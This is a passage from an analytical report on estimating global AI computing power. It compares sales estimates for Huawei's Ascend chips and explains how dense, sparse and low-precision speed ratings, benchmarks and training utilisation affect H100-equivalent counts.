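Huawei sells far more AI chips than Cambricon but publishes no comparable accounts. Epoch AI compares outside estimates of Huawei's two main chips, the Ascend 910B and the newer, faster 910C, rather than building its own model. The last column of the table below converts each source's numbers to H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's approximate ratings of 0.35 for the 910B and 0.77 for the 910C.

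| Source of 2025 estimate | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US Commerce Department | not split | not split | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Bloomberg | none given | 300,000 | none given | 230,000 (910C only) |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

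The Commerce Department's number is far below the others. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would exclude chips containing the TSMC processor dies or imported high-bandwidth memory that Huawei relied on until the US tightened its export rules. In that case, the figure would be a better guide to how many chips Huawei can make once imported parts run out than to how many it sold in 2025.

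SemiAnalysis estimates only 15% more chips in total than Bernstein, an investment research firm, but over 40% more computing power, because it counts many more 910Cs. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs is closer to Bernstein's estimate than to SemiAnalysis's.

Sources also disagreed about 2024. The Chinese news site 36Kr reported 400,000 shipments of the 910B, and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both estimated 450,000, while the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. Only SemiAnalysis gave an estimate for the first 910Cs, about 50,000.

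For 2025, Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, because it specialises in chips and explains its estimate in much more detail, while the others are known mainly through brief press reports. That choice is sensible, but the resulting estimate is overconfident. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's 2025 output is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. Bernstein's numbers give about 390,000, and the Commerce Department's give less than half of that. The interval covers uncertainty about the chips' ratings and some error in the unit counts, but makes little allowance for SemiAnalysis being wrong about the 910C.

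## From chips to computing power: how rated speeds are stated

Forecasters estimate computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the chips' rated speed. Vendors publish several rated speeds for each chip, and the highest one for Nvidia's B300 is four times the one that Epoch AI uses. By comparison, uncertainty about the B300's price changes the estimated number of chips by less than 30%.

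### How vendors calculate a peak rating

Vendors work out a chip's peak speed from its design:

peak speed = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock rate

Public figures are enough to calculate the rated speed of AMD's newest Instinct chip, the MI455X. AMD lists 256 "work group processors", which are blocks of arithmetic units, and a top clock rate of 2.4 billion cycles per second. According to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*, each block can do 65,536 4-bit operations per cycle. Multiplying the three numbers gives 40.3 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), which matches AMD's published rating.

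What counts as an operation is also a convention. Jon Peddie Research puts each of a block's four matrix units at 8,192 operations per cycle, or 32,768 per block. The vendor's figure is twice that, probably because vendors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, though the hardware does them in one step.

The result is a maximum, since the formula assumes that every unit does useful work in every cycle at the top clock rate. Verda, a cloud company, notes that GPUs can't sustain their peak clock rate because they run into power limits. Arithmetic units also sit idle while waiting for data, so real speeds are often far below the rating.

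Specifications can also change before a chip ships. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, but Nvidia now lists 19.2.

### Dense and sparse ratings

Nvidia's recent AI chips have a mode that skips zeros. If two of every four values in a block of data are zero, the chip can skip them and finish in about half the time. The rating for this mode, called the sparse rating, counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. The H100's 16-bit rating is about 989 trillion operations per second on ordinary, dense data and 1,979 trillion on sparse data. Patel and colleagues complain that Nvidia's headline figures assume sparsity, "which no one uses".

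The H100's ratings are particularly easy to mix up, because 1,979 trillion operations per second is both its sparse rating at 16 bits and its dense rating at 8 bits. Anyone who finds that figure in a table has to check which rating it is.

Nvidia's labeling of the B300's speed is contradictory. It gives an 8-bit rating of 720 petaflops for a rack of 72 chips, or 10 petaflops per chip. On its page for another version of the same rack, it marks the 720 as "without sparsity". If that were right, each B300 would equal about five H100s, and Epoch AI's estimates for the chip would all be half the correct figures.

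The label is almost certainly wrong. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU* lists 5 petaflops dense and 10 sparse for both the B300 and the earlier Blackwell chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* also gives the same 8-bit speed for this rack as for the previous one. Verda's dense figure for the whole rack is 360 petaflops, or 5 per chip.

Mixing dense and sparse ratings can also make a chip look like a big improvement on its predecessor. The table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 8-bit ratings of 4.5 petaflops for the B200 and 10 for the B300, but the first is dense and the second is sparse. The B300's dense rating is 5, and the remaining difference comes from the systems the chips are used in, not the new generation. Epoch AI notes that Blackwell chips are rated 10% higher in systems that pair them with Nvidia's Grace processors, such as the NVL72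 rack, than as standalone chips. Epoch's model applies the higher rating to all Blackwell chips, so it slightly overstates the computing power of those sold on their own.

Halving a sparse rating doesn't always give the dense one. The B300 is rated at 20 petaflops sparse and 15 dense at 4-bit precision, so a forecaster who halved the sparse rating would get 10, a third too low.

Nvidia's labels for Rubin were harder still to interpret. The company announced 50 petaflops for "inference" (running a finished model) and 35 for "training", both at 4 bits. The table on its current product page marks the inference figure as sparse and the training figure as dense. An earlier version of the table, which appears in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, doesn't mark the inference figure as sparse. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues took the 50 petaflops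 as dense and concluded that Rubin would be more than three times as fast as the B300, but Rubin's dense rating is 2.3 times the B300's.

Nvidia also advertised Rubin's inference speed as five times that of the previous-generation GB200. Nvidia rates each chip in a GB200 rack at 20 petaflops sparse and 10 dense, so the fivefold figure comes from dividing Rubin's sparse rating by the older chip's dense one. Rubin's rating is 2.5 times the older chip's when both are sparse and 3.5 times when both are dense.

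### Number formats

The usual rule is that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The H100 follows this rule from 16 to 8 bits, but the newest chips do not always. The table gives dense ratings per chip package, in petaflops. The last two columns show each chip's 16-bit and 8-bit ratings as multiples of the H100's.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100s, by 16-bit rating | H100s, by 8-bit rating |
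|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 (in a rack) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| Google TPU 8t | not given | about 6.3 | 12.6 | – | 3.2 |
| Google TPU 8i | not given | not given | 10.1 | – | – |

Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so it counts as more than twice as many H100s if the forecaster uses 8-bit speeds instead of 16-bit ones. The pattern is almost the same for the MI455X.

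The AMD figures are dense, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* confirms this for the 4-bit rating. Jon Peddie Research compares that rating with 50 petaflops for Nvidia's Rubin, which makes Rubin look about 25% faster. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* uses Rubin's dense rating of 35 petaflops, which puts AMD's chip 15% ahead.

The TPU ratings come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a post by two Google employees that gives only 4-bit speeds. They explain that native support for 4-bit numbers doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix units, so its 8-bit rating should be about half of 12.6 petaflops. They do not say this of the 8i, but if it also runs at half speed at 8 bits, it would equal about 2.6 H100s. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* announces an 8i Max with double the computing power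 of the 8i, so forecasters will need to check which chip a future sales figure refers to.

Google has also compared chips across formats. Google Cloud advertises "nearly 3x" the computing performance per pod for the 8t over its predecessor, the v7. (A pod is a group of several thousand linked TPUs.) The v7's pod is rated at 42.5 exaflops for 9,216 chips, or 4.6 petaflops per chip. That is equal to 2.3 H100s at 8 bits, so the rating must be an 8-bit one. The 8t's pod is rated at 121 exaflops, but StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* identifies this as a 4-bit figure. At 8 bits, the new pod would have about 60 exaflops, 1.4 times the v7's.

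Even an 8-bit speed rating can be ambiguous, because chips may handle integers and floating-point numbers at different speeds. Nvidia cut the dense 8-bit integer speed from about 5 quadrillion operations per second in the previous generation to less than 0.2 quadrillion in the B300. By that rating, the B300, Nvidia's best-selling chip of late 2025, would count as about a twelfth of an H100. Epoch AI avoids this problem by using whichever 8-bit rating is higher.

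### Racks and links

Nvidia's product pages for its large systems often lead with totals for a rack of 72 chips, or for something bigger. For example, Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 2 zettaflops (2 million petaflops) for inference. This is a sparse, 4-bit figure. The dense 8-bit total is 0.7 zettaflops, equivalent to about 354,000 H100s, whereas dividing the 2 zettaflops by the H100's 8-bit rating would give about 1 million.

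**Bandwidth.** Vendors can also choose how to state the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia rates the NVLink connections on its Blackwell chips at 1.8 terabytes per second, the sum of 0.9 in each direction. Patel and colleagues point out that the networking industry normally quotes only one direction.

Nvidia states some network speeds for one direction and others for both directions combined. It gives the B300 rack's network connection as 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second per GPU, which covers one direction, and Rubin's as 0.45 terabytes per second, which covers both. Rubin's connection is therefore about 2.25 times as fast in each direction, although the ratio of the two stated figures is 4.5.

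Link speeds aren't used to calculate H100-equivalents, but they matter for measures of how many requests a group of chips can serve, such as Jason Li's.

### Converting to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from dense 8-bit ratings because it understands that the leading labs now widely use 8-bit formats to train and run models. ChinaTalk uses the same definition, so its estimate for China can be compared with Epoch AI's world total.

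Converting chip counts to computing power can change the growth rate as well as the level. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a summary of its recent work, Broadcom's TPU shipments rise by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubles to 2 million H100-equivalents because the mix shifts towards more powerful versions.

For Nvidia's quarter ending in April 2026, the revenue calculation gave 1.20 to 1.54 million B300-class chips. Their computing power depends on the rating as follows:

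| Rating used for the B300 | H100s per chip | Total for 1.20 million | Total for 1.54 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8-bit, dense | 2.5 | 3.0 million | 3.9 million |
| 4-bit, dense | 7.6 | 9.1 million | 11.7 million |
| 4-bit, sparse (the headline) | 10.1 | 12.1 million | 15.6 million |

The highest total, from one company in one quarter, is about half of all the computing power that Epoch AI's data imply vendors had sold by mid-2026.

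The middle row could be reasonable for a company that can do all its work at 4 bits. The H100 has no faster mode for 4-bit numbers, so such a company might reasonably count a B300 as 7.6 H100s. But the B300 would be doing less precise arithmetic, and that figure can't be added to a world total that values other chips at 8 bits.

Epoch AI argues that the choice of format usually makes little difference, since most chips' speeds double when the number of bits is halved. This was a good approximation for the chips that made up most of the stock through 2025, but it is much worse for Rubin and the MI455X. Forecasters who publish 8-bit totals for 2027 would do well to give 16-bit totals too.

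### Total processing performance

The US government has to compare chips with different formats when it decides which ones companies may export. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. The H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits:

989 × 16 = 1,979 × 8 = about 15,800

If the results differ between formats, the highest one counts. The think tank IFP calculates that the H100 and the H200 exceed the export thresholds for TPP almost tenfold. Nvidia's weakened H20 has a TPP of only 2,368. The rules also consider a chip's performance relative to its area, so TPP alone doesn't determine whether a company may export it.

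TPP prevents a vendor from doubling a chip's score by quoting its speed at half the number of bits. But it assumes that two 4-bit operations are worth exactly one 8-bit operation, which may overvalue or undervalue 4-bit operations depending on the work. The newest chips' scores also still vary with the number of bits. The B300 scores 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4.

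Epoch AI uses TPP in its price research, where it appears to count the B300 at 4 bits. It reports that a B300 has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which fits a TPP of 60,000 rather than 40,000. The B300 therefore counts as about 3.8 H100s in Epoch AI's price data but 2.5 in its count of the world's chips.

This affects the estimate that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. B300s made up just over half of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and counting them at their 8-bit rating would lower that quarter's average performance per dollar by about 18%. It would therefore be slightly inconsistent to multiply a spending forecast by the 49% trend and treat the result as H100-equivalents.

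### Disputed ratings for Chinese chips

Nvidia and AMD at least publish specifications. For Chinese chips, forecasters often rely on press reports, and those reports disagree.

Epoch AI collected several ratings for Cambricon's Siyuan 590. The last column applies each of them to the estimated 110,200 chips sold in 2025.

| Evidence | H100s per chip | Total for 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| "80%" of an Nvidia A100 | 0.25 | 27,800 |
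| 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 0.26 | 28,500 |
| TPP of 4,493 (Bernstein) | 0.28 | 31,300 |
| 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second | 0.35 | 38,400 |

At least one of these reports is probably wrong. If the chip does 345 trillion operations at 16 bits and follows the usual pattern, it should do 690 trillion at 8 bits, not 512 trillion. The 16-bit figure appears in a photo that reportedly shows a slide from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder, so it may come from the company. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure, which fits both its definition of an H100-equivalent and the comparison with the A100. The choice of figure matters for assessing Cambricon, but it changes the total for China by only about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

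Huawei's ratings matter more because it sells more chips. The most common figure for the Ascend 910B is 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but ratings for its different versions range from 280 to 400 trillion, or 0.28 to 0.40 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 400,000 910Bs in 2024, so the year's total could range from 113,000 to 162,000 H100-equivalents depending only on the rating used.

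The 16-bit ratings for the newer 910C, 780 to 800 trillion, agree much better, but Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rating. It assumes that the 910C, like the 910B, is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. This is plausible, but most of the estimate for Huawei in 2025 depends on it. If the 910C were no faster at 8 bits, the 600,000 chips that Epoch AI counts for that year would amount to about 230,000 H100-equivalents instead of 460,000.

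The choice of format also affects comparisons between the two countries' best chips. One Rubin has the rated speed of about 11 Huawei 910Cs at 8 bits, but only 5 at 16 bits.

### Trends in rated speed

Much of the growth in chips' headline speed over the past decade came from changes in what vendors were counting. In 2023, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a roughly thousandfold increase in the inference speed of the company's chips over ten years:

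| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---:|
| Number formats | 16 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

Moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers can increase speed by a factor of 16 because the size of a multiplier circuit shrinks roughly with the square of the number of bits. Excluding the gains from number formats and sparsity, speed rose by a factor of 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31, in ten years. This is equivalent to doubling every two years, compared with every year for the full thousandfold increase.

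Epoch AI's 2023 research on hardware trends, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, had similar results. At a fixed 32-bit format, the speed of the chips in its data doubled every 2.3 years, which is about a 20-fold increase per decade. Switching from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers on dedicated matrix units gave a one-time speedup of about ten times.

Developers who can use the new formats do get these gains. AI models turned out to tolerate low precision very well, and buyers of the H100 found its 8-bit mode useful. But the trend can't continue in the same way for long, because vendors have already reached 4 bits and only two more halvings would bring them to 1 bit.

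When the same calculation is done for recent chips, the growth rate depends heavily on which number format the forecaster chooses. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, dense 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 4, or about 41% a year, while dense 8-bit speed grew by a factor of 8.8, or 72% a year. Rubin has two processor dies, while the H100 has one, so 16-bit speed per die only doubled.

*Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (Peddie, 2026) reports a far larger claim from Jensen Huang, that the Vera Rubin platform represents a 40-million-fold increase in computing power over ten years. This figure is no guide to how quickly chips improve, because Rubin's TPP is only roughly 470 times that of the P100 of 2016. The remaining factor of about 85,000 must come mostly from something else, such as comparing much larger systems.

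Forecasters will have to account for number formats as Rubin replaces Blackwell. Each Rubin counts as 3.5 B300s at 8 bits, but only 1.6 at 16 bits. The estimated 177,000 to 460,000 Rubins sold in the October 2026 quarter would add 1.6 to 4.1 million H100-equivalents by the standard 8-bit definition, and 0.7 to 1.9 million at 16 bits. Part of any apparent acceleration in the growth of global computing power in 2027 may therefore come from measuring it at 8 bits.

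## How measured performance compares with vendors' claims

Estimates in H100-equivalents use peak speeds, which chips don't sustain on real AI work. Recent Nvidia and AMD chips mostly reach between half and three-quarters of their dense ratings when they only multiply large matrices, which is nearly all of the arithmetic in an AI model. Training runs often reach only about a quarter. Vendors also publish benchmark results, which come from actual runs under agreed rules. They also claim that a new product is some number of times faster than an old one, but these comparisons can combine changes in chips, software and test conditions.

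### Peak speed

To test a peak rating, researchers have a chip multiply two large matrices repeatedly. Multiplying two square matrices with N rows takes about 2N³ operations, so they only need to measure the time to calculate the chip's speed. For N = 16,384, an H100 running at its rated 16-bit speed would take 8.9 milliseconds per multiplication.

In practice it takes at least 12. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, who work at Nvidia, ran this multiplication continuously on an H100. The chip's clock averaged 1,352 million cycles per second, but Nvidia's rating assumes 1,830 million. Even if the arithmetic units were busy in every cycle, the speed could not exceed:

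989 trillion × 1,352 ÷ 1,830 = 731 trillion operations per second

That is 74% of the rating. The clock slows down because the chip would otherwise draw too much power. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect on Nvidia's B200, which has a power limit of about 1,000 watts. Standard software already kept the arithmetic units busy in about 95% of cycles, so the researchers had little waiting time to remove. They instead rewrote the program to move less data around the chip. In one test, their version took 0.6% more cycles than the best standard one but used 5.6% less energy per multiplication. The chip could therefore run at a higher clock rate and finished the work 5.2% faster.

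A test with unrealistic data can make a chip look much faster than it is. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports that AMD's MI300A multiplied matrices up to 44.5% faster when every input was zero, presumably because multiplying zeros takes less power. An older AMD chip, the MI250X, seemed to beat its measured peak by 5% on a scientific benchmark because it was multiplying zeros.

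The table compares measured speeds with dense ratings, in trillions of operations per second. The H100 figure is the upper limit calculated above.

| Chip | Format | Rating | Measured | Share of rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 989 | at most 731 | at most 74% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 16-bit | 2,500 | about 1,375 | about 55% |
| Nvidia B300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 7,200–7,800 | 48–52% |
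| AMD MI300X, tested in 2024 | 16-bit | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |
| AMD MI300A | 16-bit | 981 | 565 | 58% |
| AMD MI300A | 8-bit | 1,961 | 1,080 | 55% |

The GB200 figure also comes from Pedersen and colleagues, who ran multiplications of several sizes for 50 minutes each. The B300 result comes from *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* by Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026). They calculated the chip's 4-bit peak from Nvidia's rating for a whole rack, and found that most other formats reached at least half of their published peaks.

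These shortfalls are much smaller in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. *GPU-Portable Real-Space Density Functional Theory Implementation on Unified-Memory Architectures* (2025) measured about 99% of peak on Nvidia's GH200, whose GPU is of the same generation as the H100, and 86% on the MI300A. Chips perform far more operations per cycle in low-precision formats, so they reach the power limit sooner. AMD gives its MI355X identical ratings at 6 and 4 bits, but SemiAnalysis predicted that the power limit would make 6-bit work at least 20% slower.

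Tests of AMD's MI300X from a few years ago show that comparing chips by their ratings can be misleading. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports five months of testing and concludes that the chip's specifications on paper did not represent its real performance. A later review, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), says the MI300X was slower than the H100 in independent tests although its 16-bit rating is 32% higher, and attributes this to AMD's immature software. A forecaster relying on the ratings would have counted each MI300X as 1.3 H100s, even though it was slower than one.

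AMD has since started publishing more realistic figures. *Posts by Ben Sander* describes two measures that the company uses alongside peak speed. "Max-achievable" speed, introduced in February 2025, is the best sustained result across a range of matrix sizes. "Typical attained" speed, introduced in October 2026, is an average over a fixed set of multiplications chosen before the test, so AMD can't select the sizes that suit its chip.

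*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports a much more favourable result for Nvidia, with the B200 reaching about 96% of peak in most formats. This is hard to believe because the paper also reports an 8-bit speed for the H200 of 3,027 trillion operations per second, which is 53% above the chip's theoretical dense maximum. Two of its tables also give B200 speeds that differ by a factor of two for the same formats.

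*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) notes that Huawei has never published specifications for the Ascend 910B chip itself, so there is no official rating to compare with measured performance.

A US Commerce Department rule from January 2026 lets companies apply for licences to export chips in the H200's class to China. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chip to confirm its specifications. The export limits refer to theoretical peak speed, so a chip that can sustain only 70% of its rating still counts at the full rating. The rule's performance ceiling excludes the B300 and Rubin, whose ratings matter far more to current estimates.

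### MLPerf and independent benchmarks

MLPerf is the main industry benchmark for AI hardware. MLCommons, a consortium that includes most of the big vendors, sets the rules and publishes training and inference results in separate rounds. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a specified model to a target quality. The inference tests measure how many requests a system can handle, or how many tokens (words or parts of words) it can produce, per second. Some also limit how long users may wait.

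Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results with their code. Other submitters, who as rivals have a reason to look for mistakes, review the entries before publication, and MLCommons can audit them. In the division meant for direct comparisons, everyone must use the same model, but they can use lower-precision numbers if the answers stay accurate enough. For example, one version of the test on Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, requires 99.9% of the original model's accuracy.

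This freedom makes it difficult to separate hardware improvements from changes in number format. Principled Technologies, a testing company, compared AMD's entry for the MI355X in Inference v6.0, the first inference round of 2026, with an entry for the older MI325X in the previous round:

| Chip | Round | Format | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---:|
| MI325X | v5.1 | 8-bit | 32,028 |
| MI355X | v6.0 | 4-bit | 100,282 |

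The newer system was 3.1 times as fast in MLPerf. If switching to 4-bit numbers doubled its speed, everything else, including better software, contributed a factor of only about 1.6. The test programs also changed between rounds. At launch, AMD claimed gains of up to 4 times over the previous generation and up to 35 times in inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* (2025). The MLPerf result is a better guide to what a buyer could expect, though it doesn't disprove the 35-times claim, which may refer to another model or baseline.

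Nvidia also did well in the 2026 inference round, and Colette Kress told investors on the company's May call that it had "swept every benchmark". But companies choose which tests to enter, so a win only shows that a system beat the other systems entered. Vendors also assign their best engineers to these entries. Principled Technologies describes AMD's entries as highly tuned and warns that those from server makers may not be. Ordinary customers could easily get less performance from the same hardware.

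The best protection against unrealistic entries is having someone else reproduce them. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* reports that AMD's partners reproduced its results, which included a cluster producing more than 1 million tokens per second. For the training rounds, AMD developed a method that uses 4-bit numbers on the MI355X. In November 2026, it published instructions for reproducing its result in the latest round, Training v6.1.

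MLPerf's rounds are months apart, and software changes much faster. SemiAnalysis runs a more frequent inference benchmark, InferenceMAX, which began with seven Nvidia and AMD systems. It tests each system at a range of speeds per user. Serving many users at once gets the most tokens from a chip, but each user waits longer for an answer. AMD's chips outperform Nvidia's of the same generation for some models and speeds and trail them for others, so no single ratio can convert AMD chips into Nvidia equivalents for inference.

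### Software improvements after the sale

On the May call, Kress also said that software and other improvements had raised throughput on the GB300, Nvidia's rack of B300s, 2.7-fold in six months. She said the cost per token had fallen by 60%, which is roughly consistent, since producing 2.7 times as many tokens on the same hardware would cut the cost of each by about 63% (1 − 1/2.7).

A gain this large means that the original software was getting no more than 37% of the output that the hardware could deliver on that work. New chips often start this way because engineers need time to learn how to program them efficiently, so a vendor that measures progress from a product's first months will report a large improvement. AMD claims similar gains for the MI300X, which had been on sale much longer. AMD says that moving from version 6 to version 7 of its software raised the chip's average speed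 by 3.5 times in inference and 3 times in training.

Better software can therefore raise the output of existing chips even if nobody buys new ones. The world's stock of H100-equivalents grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. If every chip had also gained as much from software as Nvidia claims for the GB300, the stock's output would have grown by a factor of about 7. That is much too high, since older chips have less room for improvement and Kress's figure may come from a particularly favourable model. Still, a series based on tokens would be hard to interpret, because a forecaster would have to revise the figures for chips sold years ago whenever someone released better software, whereas their rated speed stays the same.

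### What "up to 35 times" means

Nvidia's best-known claim for Vera Rubin is that it will deliver up to 35 times the inference throughput of Blackwell. In the original March announcement, Nvidia (2026) claimed this figure only for throughput per megawatt on models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Reaching it also requires a second type of rack, which contains 256 inference chips based on technology licensed from the start-up Groq. For the Rubin rack alone, Nvidia claimed up to 10 times Blackwell's throughput per watt.

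The Groq chips add little computing power. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) puts each at 1/25 of a Rubin GPU's computing performance, so a full rack of 256 matches about 10 Rubins, or 14% of a 72-GPU Rubin rack's performance. Their advantage is memory speed. Each chip can read its small internal memory at 150 terabytes per second, about seven times as fast as a Rubin reads its main memory.

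Memory speed matters most when a system serves only a few users at a time. To produce each token, the chips must read a large part of the model from memory. With many users, one read can serve all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With few users, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. Lockwood (2026), a supercomputing specialist, concludes in the blog post *GTC 2026 recap* that the Groq chips are useful for these small batches of requests, while Rubin GPUs remain the better choice for large ones. The 35-fold gain therefore applies to customers who will pay extra for very fast answers from very large models, and a provider that cares mainly about cost should expect much less.

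In May, Kress left out most of these conditions when she told investors that Vera Rubin would deliver "up to 35x higher inference throughput", without mentioning megawatts or the size of the model. She did refer to "five accelerated racks", but a listener could easily have thought that each Rubin chip was 35 times as fast as a Blackwell.

By rated 8-bit speed, a Rubin equals 3.5 B300s. If it were counted as 35 B300s instead, the low estimate of 177,000 Rubins sold in the October 2026 quarter would equal nearly 16 million H100s rather than 1.6 million. That would be about half of all the computing power vendors had sold by the middle of the year.

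### Whole systems or single chips

Nvidia argues that customers should look at the cost of producing tokens over a data centre's lifetime rather than a chip's rated speed. That cost also depends on networking, software, reliability and how long the equipment lasts. On the May call, Kress told investors that customers "do not buy GPUs" but build "AI factories", whose operators have limited power and capital.

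There are good reasons to compare systems by power and tokens per second rather than operations per second. The MI300X had a better rating than the H100 but did less work, and a data centre that can't get more electricity needs to know performance per watt. Lockwood, who otherwise criticizes Nvidia's presentation, agrees that these measures are more useful.

Lockwood mainly objects that measuring performance per watt leaves out the purchase price. Jensen Huang had used a chart to suggest that a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems could earn tens of billions of dollars a year, rising to about $150 billion with the newest hardware. Lockwood points out that this estimate leaves out the cost of building the data centre and assumes that every GPU runs at full capacity all year. He guesses that Rubin might cost close to five times as much per watt as Blackwell, which would cancel much of the gain.

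That guess now looks too high. Kress later estimated Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin, which is only 1.6 times as much. On those figures, a tenfold gain per watt would still be about a sixfold gain per dollar spent on Nvidia's equipment. Lockwood also underestimated the initial cost of a gigawatt of Blackwell. He put it at about $10 billion, less than half of what Kress expects Nvidia alone to receive.

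His doubts about the Groq racks are harder to answer. Operators have to split each request between two very different kinds of chip and move data between them, using software that was still immature in March. Many of the Groq chips would be idle at any moment, though Lockwood accepts that this wastes little power. Nvidia has also changed its plans for such add-ons quickly. It announced another inference chip, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025 but did not mention it at its conference six months later.

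A system-level comparison can help a customer choose what to buy, but it is hard to use in estimating the world's total computing power. The result depends on the AI model, the speed per user, the software version and the other equipment in the data center, and forecasters know almost none of these for most of the chips sold.

### The share of peak speed in training

For training, engineers summarise the gap between rated and delivered speed as model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

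MFU = operations the model requires per second ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each)

An MFU of 40% means the chips complete useful work at 40% of their combined peak rate. They fall short of the peak because they run into the power limit and lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. When AMD launched the MI300, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's chips often reached 40% in training, while AMD's reached less than 30%.

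Pedersen and colleagues have published more recent figures from inside Nvidia, covering 608 training jobs that one research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs, and their average MFU was 25.1%. MFU did not fall consistently as jobs got larger. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, while the nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 13.6%. A separate review of several large internal clusters found an average of about 20%. Pedersen and colleagues say people consider 35 to 50% healthy.

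These were research jobs, many of them experiments that nobody had spent much time optimising. One robotics job on 256 GPUs became 2.5 times as efficient after engineers turned off a debugging option that someone had left on. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run would probably catch such a mistake early, so 25% may be too low for the biggest runs.

Reported MFU can also be wrong because the software usually calculates the number of operations from a formula for the model's design, and the formula may not fit a new design. One job in Nvidia's fleet appeared to reach 54%, which would have been among the fleet's best results. The software had overcounted the operations about threefold, and the corrected figure was 18%.

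MFU also depends on which peak rating it is measured against. During a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers alone. The chips did about as many operations per second as before, but MFU rose because the 16-bit peak is lower.

### When to use peak speed

Peak speed is better for adding up the computing power of the world's chips and comparing one year with another, because vendors publish it for most chips and it doesn't change after the sale. Delivered speed is needed to estimate what a company can do with its chips, such as how large a model it can train.

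Suppose that a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 16-bit precision. At peak speed, the chips would do 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The result at different levels of MFU would be:

25%: 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations

40%: 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

These are about 9 and 15 times the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, so a forecaster who multiplied that speed by a 40% MFU measured at 16 bits would get 6.2 × 10²⁶, double the correct answer.

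Peak speed and delivered speed grow at the same rate only if chips keep reaching the same share of their peak, and that share may be falling. Nvidia rates a GB200 chip at 2.5 times an H100's 16-bit speed. In tests, the GB200 reached 55% of its peak and the H100 at most 74%, so the GB200 does about 1.9 times as much work. This comparison is rough because the tests used different mixtures of matrix sizes. If Rubin's power limit holds it back in the same way, its delivered speed will also rise by less than its rating.

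## From chips sold to chips installed, and who has them

The estimates so far count chips when they are sold. To estimate how much computing power is running and who has it, a forecaster has to follow the chips through server makers and data centres, where companies disclose much less.

### Delays between sale and operation

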